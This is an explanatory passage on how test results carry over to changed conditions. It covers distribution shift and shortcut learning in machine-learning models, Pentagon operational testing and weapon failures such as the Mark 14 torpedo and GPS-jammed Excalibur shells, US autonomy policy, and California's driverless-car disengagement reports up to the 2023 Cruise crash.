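Some rules that fit the training data rely on shortcuts. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model may treat any animal on grass as a cow. The link between grass and cows is a *spurious correlation*, which Liu and colleagues define as a non-causal pattern in the training data that changes in the test data.

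D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Winkler and colleagues reported that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink marks in the photographs. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not contain. The ink therefore helped to predict the diagnosis, and a model that ignored it would score lower on photographs from the same source. But in use, the model is supposed to help the doctor make that judgement, so the lesion may not be marked yet.

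In the ink case, using the shortcut helps a model fit the training data, so every well-trained model will tend to use it. With underspecification, a model can fit the data equally well with or without the shortcut, so some models use it and others don't. Developers may then be able to remove the shortcut without lowering the test score.

D'Amour and colleagues found signs of this in a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test, which most patients have in the morning. Patients who need closer monitoring also have it at other times. The time of a test can therefore indicate illness, but it partly depends on ward routine, which differs between hospitals. The team trained 15 versions of the model on the records of about 700,000 patients, and the versions' test scores ranged from 34.6 to 36.6. When the researchers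 shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their seed also changed their decisions on the altered data, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time stamps scored just as well on the unaltered data.

Developers can also discourage shortcuts during training. In Just Train Twice, a method from Liu and colleagues, developers first train a simple model, find the examples it gets wrong, and give those more weight when they train the final model. Those examples are likely to include any cows on beaches, but the method only helps if the training data contains some.

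### A rebuilt test and a new hospital

Seeds and shortcuts matter less if new data closely resembles the old. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested how close the resemblance has to be. They built a second ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. The task and the kinds of object were the same, but small differences in how people had gathered and selected the photographs lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points.

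Researchers also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, and models lost accuracy there too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) report in *Accuracy on the Line* that people do about equally well on the old and new versions. They also tested models trained only on ImageNet, which could not have picked up the quirks of CIFAR-10. These models still lost accuracy on the new version, but less. Part of the original drop therefore seems to come from training on the old collection, and part from new images that were harder for the methods of the time.

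The WILDS collection (Koh et al., 2021) tests models on changes in data that occur in practice. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes it as ten real-world datasets on which large performance gaps persisted, even for methods that did very well on artificial tests. In one dataset, models decide whether small patches of tissue from breast-cancer patients contain a tumour. They train on slides from several hospitals and are tested on slides from another, where staff stain and photograph the tissue differently.

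Miller and colleagues trained many models on this task. Among those that were right 95 per cent of the time on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Large differences remained even after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. The new hospital could therefore learn almost nothing from the test scores about which of these models would work best there.

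### A straight line from old scores to new ones

For many other changes in conditions, test scores are a much better guide. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on two kinds of data, the first similar to its training data and the second from changed conditions. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the second kind against its accuracy on the first. For several kinds of change, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

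The researchers did not use raw percentages. Accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent, so a trend that is straight in the middle of the range usually has to bend near the top. They converted each accuracy with the *probit* function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. On this scale, the step from 98 to 99 per cent is about as long as the step from 50 to 61. They then fitted:

probit(new accuracy) = slope × probit(old accuracy) + offset

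Suppose one model scores 70 per cent on the old data and 58 per cent on the new, and a second scores 90 and 80. After a probit transform of the scores, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.84 and an offset of −0.24. It predicts that a third model scoring 95 per cent on the old data will score about 87 per cent on the new.

A real fit uses many more models. The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

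| Change in conditions | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test (version 10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Artificial fog on CIFAR-10 images | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

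Nearly every model lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the models kept almost the same order. A developer who had fitted a line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the rebuilt one could predict which model would do best and roughly how well it would do. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't allow such predictions because it only limits how much worse a model can become.

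Modern networks also lay on the same line as much simpler methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it. Earlier studies cited by Miller and colleagues found that many techniques designed to make models robust did no better than ordinary training when tested on the rebuilt ImageNet, ObjectNet or the satellite images. On this evidence, a developer can improve accuracy under such changes by improving the ordinary test score.

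Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation for the straight line. Suppose a model has to separate two classes whose examples form two round clouds of points. Its accuracy depends on how far apart the clouds are compared with their width. If new conditions draw the clouds together or widen them, every model's probit score shrinks by the same factor, which is the slope of the line. If the clouds move to 70 per cent of their original distance and keep their width, a model with 90 per cent accuracy falls to about 81.5 per cent. The proof still holds if the clouds also move in a random direction, but not if an opponent who knows the models chooses the direction.

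To estimate the slope and offset, the developer must already have examples from the new conditions, with the right answers, to score the models on. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to manage without the answers, by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other. The developer still needs images from the new conditions, and the models' accuracies must still fall along a line.

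### Where the line breaks

Models' test accuracy did not precisely predict their accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because patches from the same slide look alike, so the test contains fewer independent examples than patches. When they imitated this with near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on new data became much harder to predict from test accuracy.

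Plain random noise on CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory had predicted. But the theory cannot yet explain in general why fog gives a close linear fit and random noise doesn't, so a developer can't know in advance whether a new kind of change will give one.

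Sometimes, the better a model's test score, the worse it tends to do on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

A higher average score can also hide a lower score on one kind of data. Suppose 60 per cent of a hospital's X-rays are of one kind and 40 per cent of another. Model A reads 80 per cent of each kind correctly. Model B reads 76 per cent of the first kind and 95 per cent of the second correctly, or just under 84 per cent overall. Most patients would still be better off with model A, because it reads the more common kind of X-ray more accurately.

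Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard datasets for groups of examples on which models with better test scores do worse on new data. In one experiment, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to say whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 new X-rays, models that were more accurate on the old data tended to be more accurate on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. But they found 55,000 of these X-rays, about 77 per cent, on which the correlation was −0.60, so models with better test scores tended to do worse. The problem affected recognisable groups, including patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

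A search through 71,433 images may find, by luck, a group that reverses a trend, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on another. Random groups of images kept the upward trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend. The reversal was weaker but did not go away when the two sets of models had different network designs.

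The group was smaller in some other datasets. For wildlife photographs from a new camera site, the correlation was 0.89 across all the images but −0.77 in about a sixth of them, which included infrared shots and partly hidden animals. In a set of sketches, the search found only a mild reversal, in about 8 per cent of the images.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a change in data reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. When those conditions hold, the strong upward line disappears. The paper's audit found that most leading datasets still show the line, so they are poor tests of whether models avoid shortcuts. In the cow example, a collection from another country would not reveal the shortcut if its cows also stood on grass.

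These datasets could favour the models even if nobody chose them for that purpose, because researchers usually build a new test set by changing the hospital, camera or year, and a shortcut can survive such a change. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for events that upset the usual patterns, such as a pandemic. But a collection of datasets chosen because the line fails would not show how often it fails in ordinary use either. The disagreement is about how often real changes break the patterns that models rely on, and neither the original datasets nor the audit measures that.

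The chest X-ray evidence is harder to dismiss, because Salaudeen and colleagues used the same new data that produced the upward line. It shows that a strong overall correlation can occur alongside worse results for most patients.

### Models trained on very large collections

Training on more varied data can reduce the drops in score on damaged images. On pixelated images, ResNet-50 fell by 56 percentage points from its ordinary score, and BiT fell by 31. BiT dates from 2020, so current models can do at least as well. But the scores of BiT's copies still varied much more on damaged images than on ordinary ones. On images with altered contrast, their standard deviation was about 20 times as large as on the ordinary test, so the extra data had raised the scores without removing the underspecification.

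Miller and colleagues found that the benefit of training first on ImageNet depends on the task. Models trained this way scored higher on both old and new satellite images, but the relationship between the two scores was the same as for models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, the relationship was different. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles. This would help with a new camera position on the ground but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

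It is often unclear whether a test is new to the latest models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers once designed tests in visual styles that the training data lacked. Training collections gathered from the web now cover so many kinds of image that they may already include the test's style. A high score on sketches then shows that the model can handle sketches, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle a style that the web does not contain.

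Salaudeen and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, on the groups of images where the trend had reversed. Without special training for these tasks, the models showed a positive trend again, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the training data may have included both the old and the new images, or neither. In either case, the comparison would no longer be between familiar and unfamiliar data.

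### Using the line for assurance

Miller and colleagues conjecture that for changes such as the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line predicts new accuracy to within one percentage point, at least for models trained in the ordinary way on the original data. That is precise enough to choose between most models, but not to support a claim of less than one failure in a million, because one percentage point is 10,000 times that failure rate.

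If a claim can tolerate that margin, developers can use the line for changes like those they have already measured. Miller and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a similar trend under similar changes. A developer who has fitted a line at several new wildlife sites can therefore make a rough prediction for another site with similar cameras and animals, but should also separately check important groups, such as night-time photographs. If snow covers the lens for half the year at the next site, the developer has no fitted line to use until someone collects and labels photographs taken through snow.

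## Weapons: from the test range to combat

Armed forces usually have to choose a weapon before the war in which they will use it. The United States therefore tries to simulate the conditions of war by having ordinary troops use the weapon on a mock mission, often against a mock enemy. Before this test, engineers try the weapon under more controlled conditions. Comparing the two sets of results is a rare chance to see how a failure rate changes when the conditions change but the system stays nearly the same.

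### Two stages of testing

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes how the Pentagon tests a major weapon after the manufacturer has finished its own trials. In *developmental testing*, which often takes several years, engineers check components first and then the whole system. The tests usually follow a script, and the operators are rarely typical users. In *operational testing*, which usually lasts only a few months, typical troops operate and maintain the weapon on missions that are as realistic as safety and other constraints allow.

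An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the second stage for major weapons and reports the results to Congress. According to the advocacy group POGO in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, federal law bars manufacturers from taking part so that they can't influence the outcome.

Testers call a weapon *effective* if it can accomplish its mission when everything works, and *suitable* if troops can count on it to work when they need it. Suitability depends on reliability, maintenance, training and safety.

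The National Research Council points out that operational tests are too short to reveal metal fatigue, ageing and other problems of long use. The timing error in the Patriot missile system was also easy to miss in short trials, because it grew the longer a battery stayed switched on.

### The gap between the stages

The Council reports a comparison of the average time between failures in developmental and operational testing for 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. A system that averaged 200 hours between failures in developmental testing and 100 in operational testing would have a ratio of 2. The estimates from developmental testing were often too optimistic, and some systems met their reliability requirement there but missed it in operational testing. The Army's analysts chose systems with the same reliability measure in both stages and little time between the tests. But the Pentagon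 did not require testers to define or score failures the same way in both stages, so differences in counting may account for part of the gap.

The Council gives four likely causes. Developmental tests use highly trained operators, leave out enemy systems and countermeasures, follow a sequence of events that the operators often know in advance, and represent some functions only by simulation. This use of simulation may explain why problems between connected parts often first appear in operational tests.

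Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the Council an example of a vehicle with a turret. In developmental testing, the vehicle stood still and drew its power from the base, and the contractor's technicians operated it. In operational testing, soldiers drove it on its own power. The turret accounted for 8 per cent of the failure rate in the first stage and 60.4 per cent in the second.

Analysts also reweighted the developmental results to match the expected pattern of missions, much as the makers of the stop-sign camera could reweight their tests for glare. This raised the turret's share of failures to only 23.9 per cent. Reweighting made the ratio of turret failures to all other failures about 3.6 times as high as in the original developmental results, but in the operational test it was more than 17 times as high. A test of a parked vehicle contains no data on driving for analysts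 to reweight.

Ellner objected to demanding a higher score in the first stage to allow for the gap, because reliability can't go above 100 per cent and even a perfect score means little if the test can't produce the failures that happen in use. The Council prefers to make the first stage more realistic. For example, ordinary units could try out early versions, and testers could stop telling operators what will happen next.

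Test reports can hide a weakness that testers have found. Reliability requirements are usually averages over all the expected missions, so a weapon can meet its requirement and still fail often in extreme heat. The National Research Council advises testers to report results for such conditions separately. If engineers can't fix the weakness, commanders may have to stop using the weapon for some missions.

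### How many weapons pass

Many weapons do poorly in operational testing. The National Research Council reports that of 52 systems DOT&E evaluated for Congress from 2006 to 2011, half missed their reliability threshold and 30 per cent were unsuitable. The Pentagon cancelled none of them. Commanders therefore get a warning from a poor operational test, but the weapon may still enter service.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives more recent figures. The table counts only systems that fully met the standard for each judgement. "Survivable" means able to withstand attack, including cyberattack.

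| Judgement | Fiscal years 2016–2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The 2025 sample is too small to show much of a trend. If each system still had a 53 per cent chance of being effective, four or fewer out of 11 would pass about one year in five. The fall in suitability is harder to explain by chance, since a result that low would occur about 6 per cent of the time if the underlying rate had not changed, but the systems evaluated also differ from year to year.

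DOT&E judges the tests as well as the weapons. In 2025 it found the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Some tested systems differed from those troops would receive, and some test ranges could not reproduce realistic conditions. DOT&E also approved many test plans only conditionally, often because they covered too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical conditions.

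### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. It carried a secret magnetic exploder, the Mark 6, designed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where an explosion does the most damage. A steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field around it, and the exploder reacted to that distortion.

Clay Blair tells the story in *Silent Victory* (1975), his history of the American submarine war against Japan. The Navy developed the magnetic exploder at Newport, Rhode Island. In 1926 it tested an early version by firing two live torpedoes at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it. The Navy fired no more live magnetic torpedoes at a ship before the war.

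Submarines then took the exploder to the Pacific, where the magnetic field has a different direction. If we treat the Earth as a simple bar magnet, the angle at which the field points into the ground is:

tan(angle) = 2 × tan(magnetic latitude)

At a magnetic latitude of 50 degrees, roughly that of Newport, Earth's magnetic field points about 67 degrees below horizontal. At 10 degrees from the magnetic equator, the angle is about 19 degrees, and the vertical part of the field is less than a quarter as strong. A ship's own magnetism depends partly on the field around it, so the disturbance beneath the same ship has a different shape and strength in the two places. In the Pacific, some torpedoes exploded before they reached their targets, and others passed underneath without exploding.

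The designers knew that the Earth's magnetic field varied with location. The cruiser *Indianapolis* had fired about a hundred practice torpedoes near the equator, with instruments in place of warheads. These trials gave the Navy thousands of magnetic readings, but they did not show whether a production exploder would sink an enemy ship there.

The torpedo also ran about three metres too deep, partly because testers had used practice warheads that were lighter than the real ones. Submarine officers in Western Australia demonstrated the depth error in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net and measuring the height of the holes. The firing pin in the contact exploder could also jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely.

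Each fault made the others harder to find. A crew whose torpedo passed under a ship without exploding could blame either its depth or its exploder. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic exploder in June 1943, a year and a half into the war. Because the faults overlapped, nobody can say exactly how many torpedoes failed because of the change in magnetic field.

### Excalibur shells under jamming

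Excalibur is an artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A jammer 20 kilometres from the shell is a thousand times closer than a satellite. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so if both transmit equally strongly towards the shell, the jammer's signal arrives a million times stronger. A receiver can filter out some of the jamming.

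Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in written testimony in March 2024 that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, only 6 per cent did.

In May 2024 *The Washington Post* reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that also put the success rate below 10 per cent. In that account, the rate fell over several months of 2023, and Ukraine then stopped using the shells. The two sources differ on how quickly the rate fell, and neither gives a full record of shots and hits, but both report that the shell worked well at first and later rarely hit its target.

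American testers had known about this kind of weakness for years. A DOT&E report from the time of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq mentions field tests that found possible vulnerabilities in weapons when GPS signals deteriorated. Testers can put jammers on a range, but they have to choose the jammers' number, strength and position. In Ukraine, Russian units could change all three after seeing where the shells landed. Even the early 70 per cent hit rate, which came from combat, did not predict the rate six weeks later.

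### A target recogniser and a new sensor angle

In December 2021 Patrick Tucker reported in *Defense One* on an experimental Air Force program for recognising targets. Major General Daniel Simpson said that developers had trained the program on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When they gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time.

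The program's 90 per cent confidence was its own estimate of how likely it was to be right, not its measured accuracy on those images. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

A common way to calculate confidence shows how this can happen. A recogniser gives each possible answer a raw score, and the program converts the scores into percentages:

confidence in an answer = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the answers

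If "missile" scores 2.2 and "no missile" scores 0, the confidence in "missile" is about 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 per cent, because e^2.2 is about 9 and e^0 is 1. The formula uses only the scores of the possible answers and does not measure how closely the image resembles the training images, so an unfamiliar image can still produce high confidence.

Developers can check a recogniser's confidence against its results. If it is well *calibrated*, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. But this check is also a test, and it holds only for conditions like those they tested. If they calibrate a recogniser on oblique images, they still don't know how often the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence will be correct for images taken from above.

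Simpson's short anecdote omits the number of images, and both the angle and the number of missiles changed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The cause is common, though. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, states that AI models in service are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways.

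The National Academies' committee concluded that strictly separating developmental and operational testing, which had worked well for most aircraft, does not work for AI. It recommended monitoring models in service, recording the situations in which they fail, and retraining and retesting them. This lets developers respond to new conditions, but only after someone has encountered them, and testing must start again after each retraining. The committee also notes that units at the front often lack the data connections that commercial retraining systems need.

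### Opponents look for the untested condition

The magnetic field that interfered with the Mark 14 in the Pacific was natural, but Russia used jammers in Ukraine to defeat weapons like Excalibur. Earlier calculations of failure rates assumed that an opponent can choose the worst condition. In practice, opponents first have to find it, and they get many chances to look once a weapon is in use.

Suppose a weapon fails in only one of 100 conditions. An opponent who can create any of them and tries each in turn will, within 100 attempts, find the one that makes the weapon fail, and can then keep using it.

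Real opponents usually have some idea of where a weapon is vulnerable. They can examine captured weapons, or reason that a satellite-guided shell will depend on the satellite's signal. A successful countermeasure also affects every weapon of the same design at once, so a strong jammer can send a whole salvo off course, whereas ordinary wear might disable only one shell.

Testers can play the opponent and may find many weaknesses, but they usually have only the weeks of the test, while an enemy may have years. After engineers fix one weakness, the enemy can start looking for the next, so a fixed list of countermeasures goes out of date in a way that a list of road surfaces does not.

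Published test results may also help an enemy find the conditions in which a weapon fails. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, saying this would strengthen operational security. The advocacy group POGO republished the reports, arguing that the public should have ready access to them. The troops who will carry a weapon and the legislators who pay for it also need to know about those conditions. Congress already allows for both concerns to some extent by letting DOT&E put sensitive findings in classified reports.

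### Faults that tests caught

The torpedo, the shell and the recogniser are well known because they failed. They show that a change of conditions can ruin a weapon's performance, but we can't estimate from three chosen failures how often this happens. We would need a list of all the weapons that went from testing into combat, including those that worked.

Some weapons did work in combat. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs, each weighing 30,000 pounds, on Iranian underground nuclear sites, in the weapon's first publicly reported combat use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that DOT&E found the bombs guided accurately to their aimpoints and functioned as intended. DOT&E then removed the weapon from its oversight list. Even if the 14 drops were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure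 rate would be about 19 per cent. All 14 came from one operation against similar targets, so they are weaker evidence about other conditions.

Tests also reveal many faults before a system is used in combat. An early test of the PAC-3, the Patriot system's newer missile, failed when the system tried to fire two missiles in quick succession. Engineers traced the failure to a software problem and corrected it. DOT&E records that the system later engaged two ballistic missile threats in combat, firing missiles in rapid sequence.

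In 2025, the Navy's AARGM-ER, a missile that attacks air-defence radars, succeeded in only one of three tests, according to FlightGlobal. The same article describes a new jamming pod for aircraft that did at least as well as the older one against the threats on the test range. Testers still judged the new pod unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable.

In the 115 delayed programmes that DOT&E examined, the most common cause of delay was a performance problem that testing had revealed. Only 26 had problems with the running of the tests, and all 26 also had at least one other cause of delay. Programme managers sometimes complain that testing delays weapons. DOT&E was defending its own work, but a delay caused by a real fault is a sign that the test worked.

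A former director wrote in another DOT&E report that, without adequate operational testing, the Pentagon would not have known the specific conditions in which its systems work. No system is perfect in all conditions or against every threat, so knowing those conditions may be more useful to a commander than a pass or fail result. A crew that knows its shells miss under heavy jamming can use a different weapon when that happens.

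### What US policy asks for

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the version that took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing one from 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and one of its aims is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Its demands call for both kinds of evidence:

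| Demand in the 2023 directive | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Realistic developmental and operational tests | Effects |
| Working as expected against opponents who adapt | Mainly effects |
| New tests after changes to the system | Effects |
| Verification of hardware and software | Both, because engineers can use tests or analysis |
| Keeping to set limits of time and area, or else stopping or asking the operator | Design, with tests to confirm it |
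| Controls that trained operators can readily understand | Design, with tests to confirm it |
| Protection against tampering | Design, with tests to confirm it |

The limit on time and area depends less than the other demands on foreseeing every situation. If a separate mechanism reliably enforces it, a weapon that misreads an unfamiliar scene can do harm only within the permitted area and period. The weapon may still select the wrong target within those limits, so testers also need to measure how well it recognises targets.

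Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. According to the copy of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, an online archive, a weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its operating environment or the expected countermeasures differ substantially. This rule treats approval as an assurance claim about particular conditions, so a target recogniser approved for oblique images would not automatically be approved for images from above. But a new review depends on someone noticing that the conditions have changed and judging the difference to be substantial.

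In February 2025 the Pentagon added two guidebooks on developmental testing, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems. They offer advice and do not replace the directive's requirements. Much of the advice is about checking what a system does, by testing the model as well as the complete system, combining simulations with live trials, and continuing to test as the system changes. The advice on design includes *runtime assurance*, in which a simpler component, called a guard, checks or limits a less trusted one while the system runs.

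A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to submit a new version of the directive, so a new text may have replaced the 2023 requirements. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the Secretary how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped write the earlier policies, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. Another former official thought it emphasised the right things about testing and control. But the safeguards will depend heavily on the details of the new directive, according to a Breaking Defense article. Congress may also set its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.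 It is uncertain whether the Senate's rules will win final passage.

### The independent test office since 2025

Applying directives and guidebooks takes people who can judge whether a test was realistic. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year and help the Pentagon deploy weapons faster. According to a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal spending, the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, Breaking Defense reports.

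The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Staff cuts don't explain every removal, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some programmes and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts limit both the depth and the breadth of DOT&E's oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in areas of warfare they did not know well. One gap in expertise was in electronic warfare, which includes GPS jamming. Staff thought the added work and the gaps in expertise made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. These are the staff's judgements, and it is too early to check them against results. The share of tests that DOT&E found adequate in fiscal 2025 was similar to that in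 earlier years, but fiscal 2025 ended only four months after the cuts were ordered.

DOT&E now wants to reduce or remove the separation between the manufacturer's tests, developmental tests and operational tests, and to use data from all three. This could help if it brings ordinary users and realistic threats into testing earlier, as the National Research Council recommended. A previous GAO review found that the Pentagon's policies for its most expensive types of programme largely left out practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly.

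But pooling the data could also make the final judgement too optimistic if the early tests overstated performance. The National Research Council calls combining results from the two stages a difficult research problem, because the users, the conditions and the system itself may all differ. Adding many hours of parked testing to the turreted vehicle's short operational test would have made the turret look more reliable than it was when soldiers drove the vehicle.

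In February 2026, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

Even a weapon under oversight can reach troops before its main operational test. The AARGM-ER, the missile that succeeded in one of three tests in 2025, should reach its first operational units early in fiscal 2027. FlightGlobal reports that DOT&E expects the missile's main operational test only after that.

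## Driverless cars: disengagement counts, crash records and new road conditions

Companies that run driverless cars can watch them in real traffic every day, whereas armed forces see little of a new weapon in combat before they have to rely on it. The companies can therefore collect evidence of real-world effects much faster than testers can on a test range. For about a decade, the best-known public measure was the number of miles each company's test cars drove per disengagement, calculated from reports the companies filed with the state of California.

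### Counting disengagements

A *disengagement* is an event in which a test vehicle's automated driving switches off because of a failure or for safety. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition. In a car with a test driver, an event counted as a disengagement if the automation shut off after a failure or if safety required the driver to take over immediately. In a car without a test driver, it counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to switch the automation off.

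California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined a disengagement, but each company decided which of its own events met the definition. Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors, announced that it had averaged one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, according to The Robot Report. The word "reportable" suggests that Cruise also had disengagements it did not count. Most companies, including Cruise and its rival Waymo, called the disengagement reports misleading.

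Miles per disengagement depends partly on the route. Suppose a system needs a human to take over once every 50,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 5,000 miles in a city centre. A company that does 90 per cent of its testing in the suburbs and the rest in the city centre will average one disengagement about every 26,000 miles. If it instead does 90 per cent in the city centre and the rest in the suburbs, it will average one about every 5,500 miles. Its engineers will learn more from the harder route, but the company's figure will be almost five times worse with the same software.

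The disengagement rate also depends on how cautious the test driver is. Suppose a car meets 20 awkward moments in 100,000 miles and would mishandle two of them. A driver who takes over at all 20 produces one disengagement per 5,000 miles, while a driver who could somehow take over only for the two failures would produce one per 50,000. A company could move towards the second figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, but that would make the testing more dangerous.

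Company policy also affects which driving appears in the reports. Companies did not have to include tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. The definition of a disengagement did not cover cases where a remote worker advised a car without switching off its automation.

A disengagement adds one to the count whether the cause is a serious malfunction or a nervous driver touching the brake. For example, in October 2021, small rounding errors caused the software in a Pony.ai test car to falsely detect that it had lost track of the car's position. The automation shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

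Analysts still used the disengagement figures because they had little other data. In MarkLines' *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* (2024), the research company VSI Labs examined nine years of reports and called the data limited, but the main public source for judging how the companies were doing. The California DMV states in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

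The reports also covered only driving under test permits. In the latest period, from December 2024 to November 2025, companies logged more than 9 million test miles, almost half of them without a driver. Companies with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, did not have to report disengagements in that service, so most driverless travel in California fell outside the reports. The State Assembly puts Waymo's driving at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all companies together reported about 23 million test miles over roughly the same period.

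### Cruise's record and the crash of October 2023

Cruise's report for 2022 listed nine disengagements in just over 863,000 miles, or about one every 96,000 miles. By this measure, its cars had improved more than threefold in two years.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and drove away. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

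A count of takeovers could not show how a car would behave with an injured person underneath it. Probably nothing similar had happened in the 863,000 miles. If so, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of such events at no more than about one per 288,000 miles. Cruise drove about 2 million driverless test miles in the next reporting year, so its record was compatible with up to about seven such events in that year.

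The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service three weeks later (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The State Assembly's account links the decision to claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

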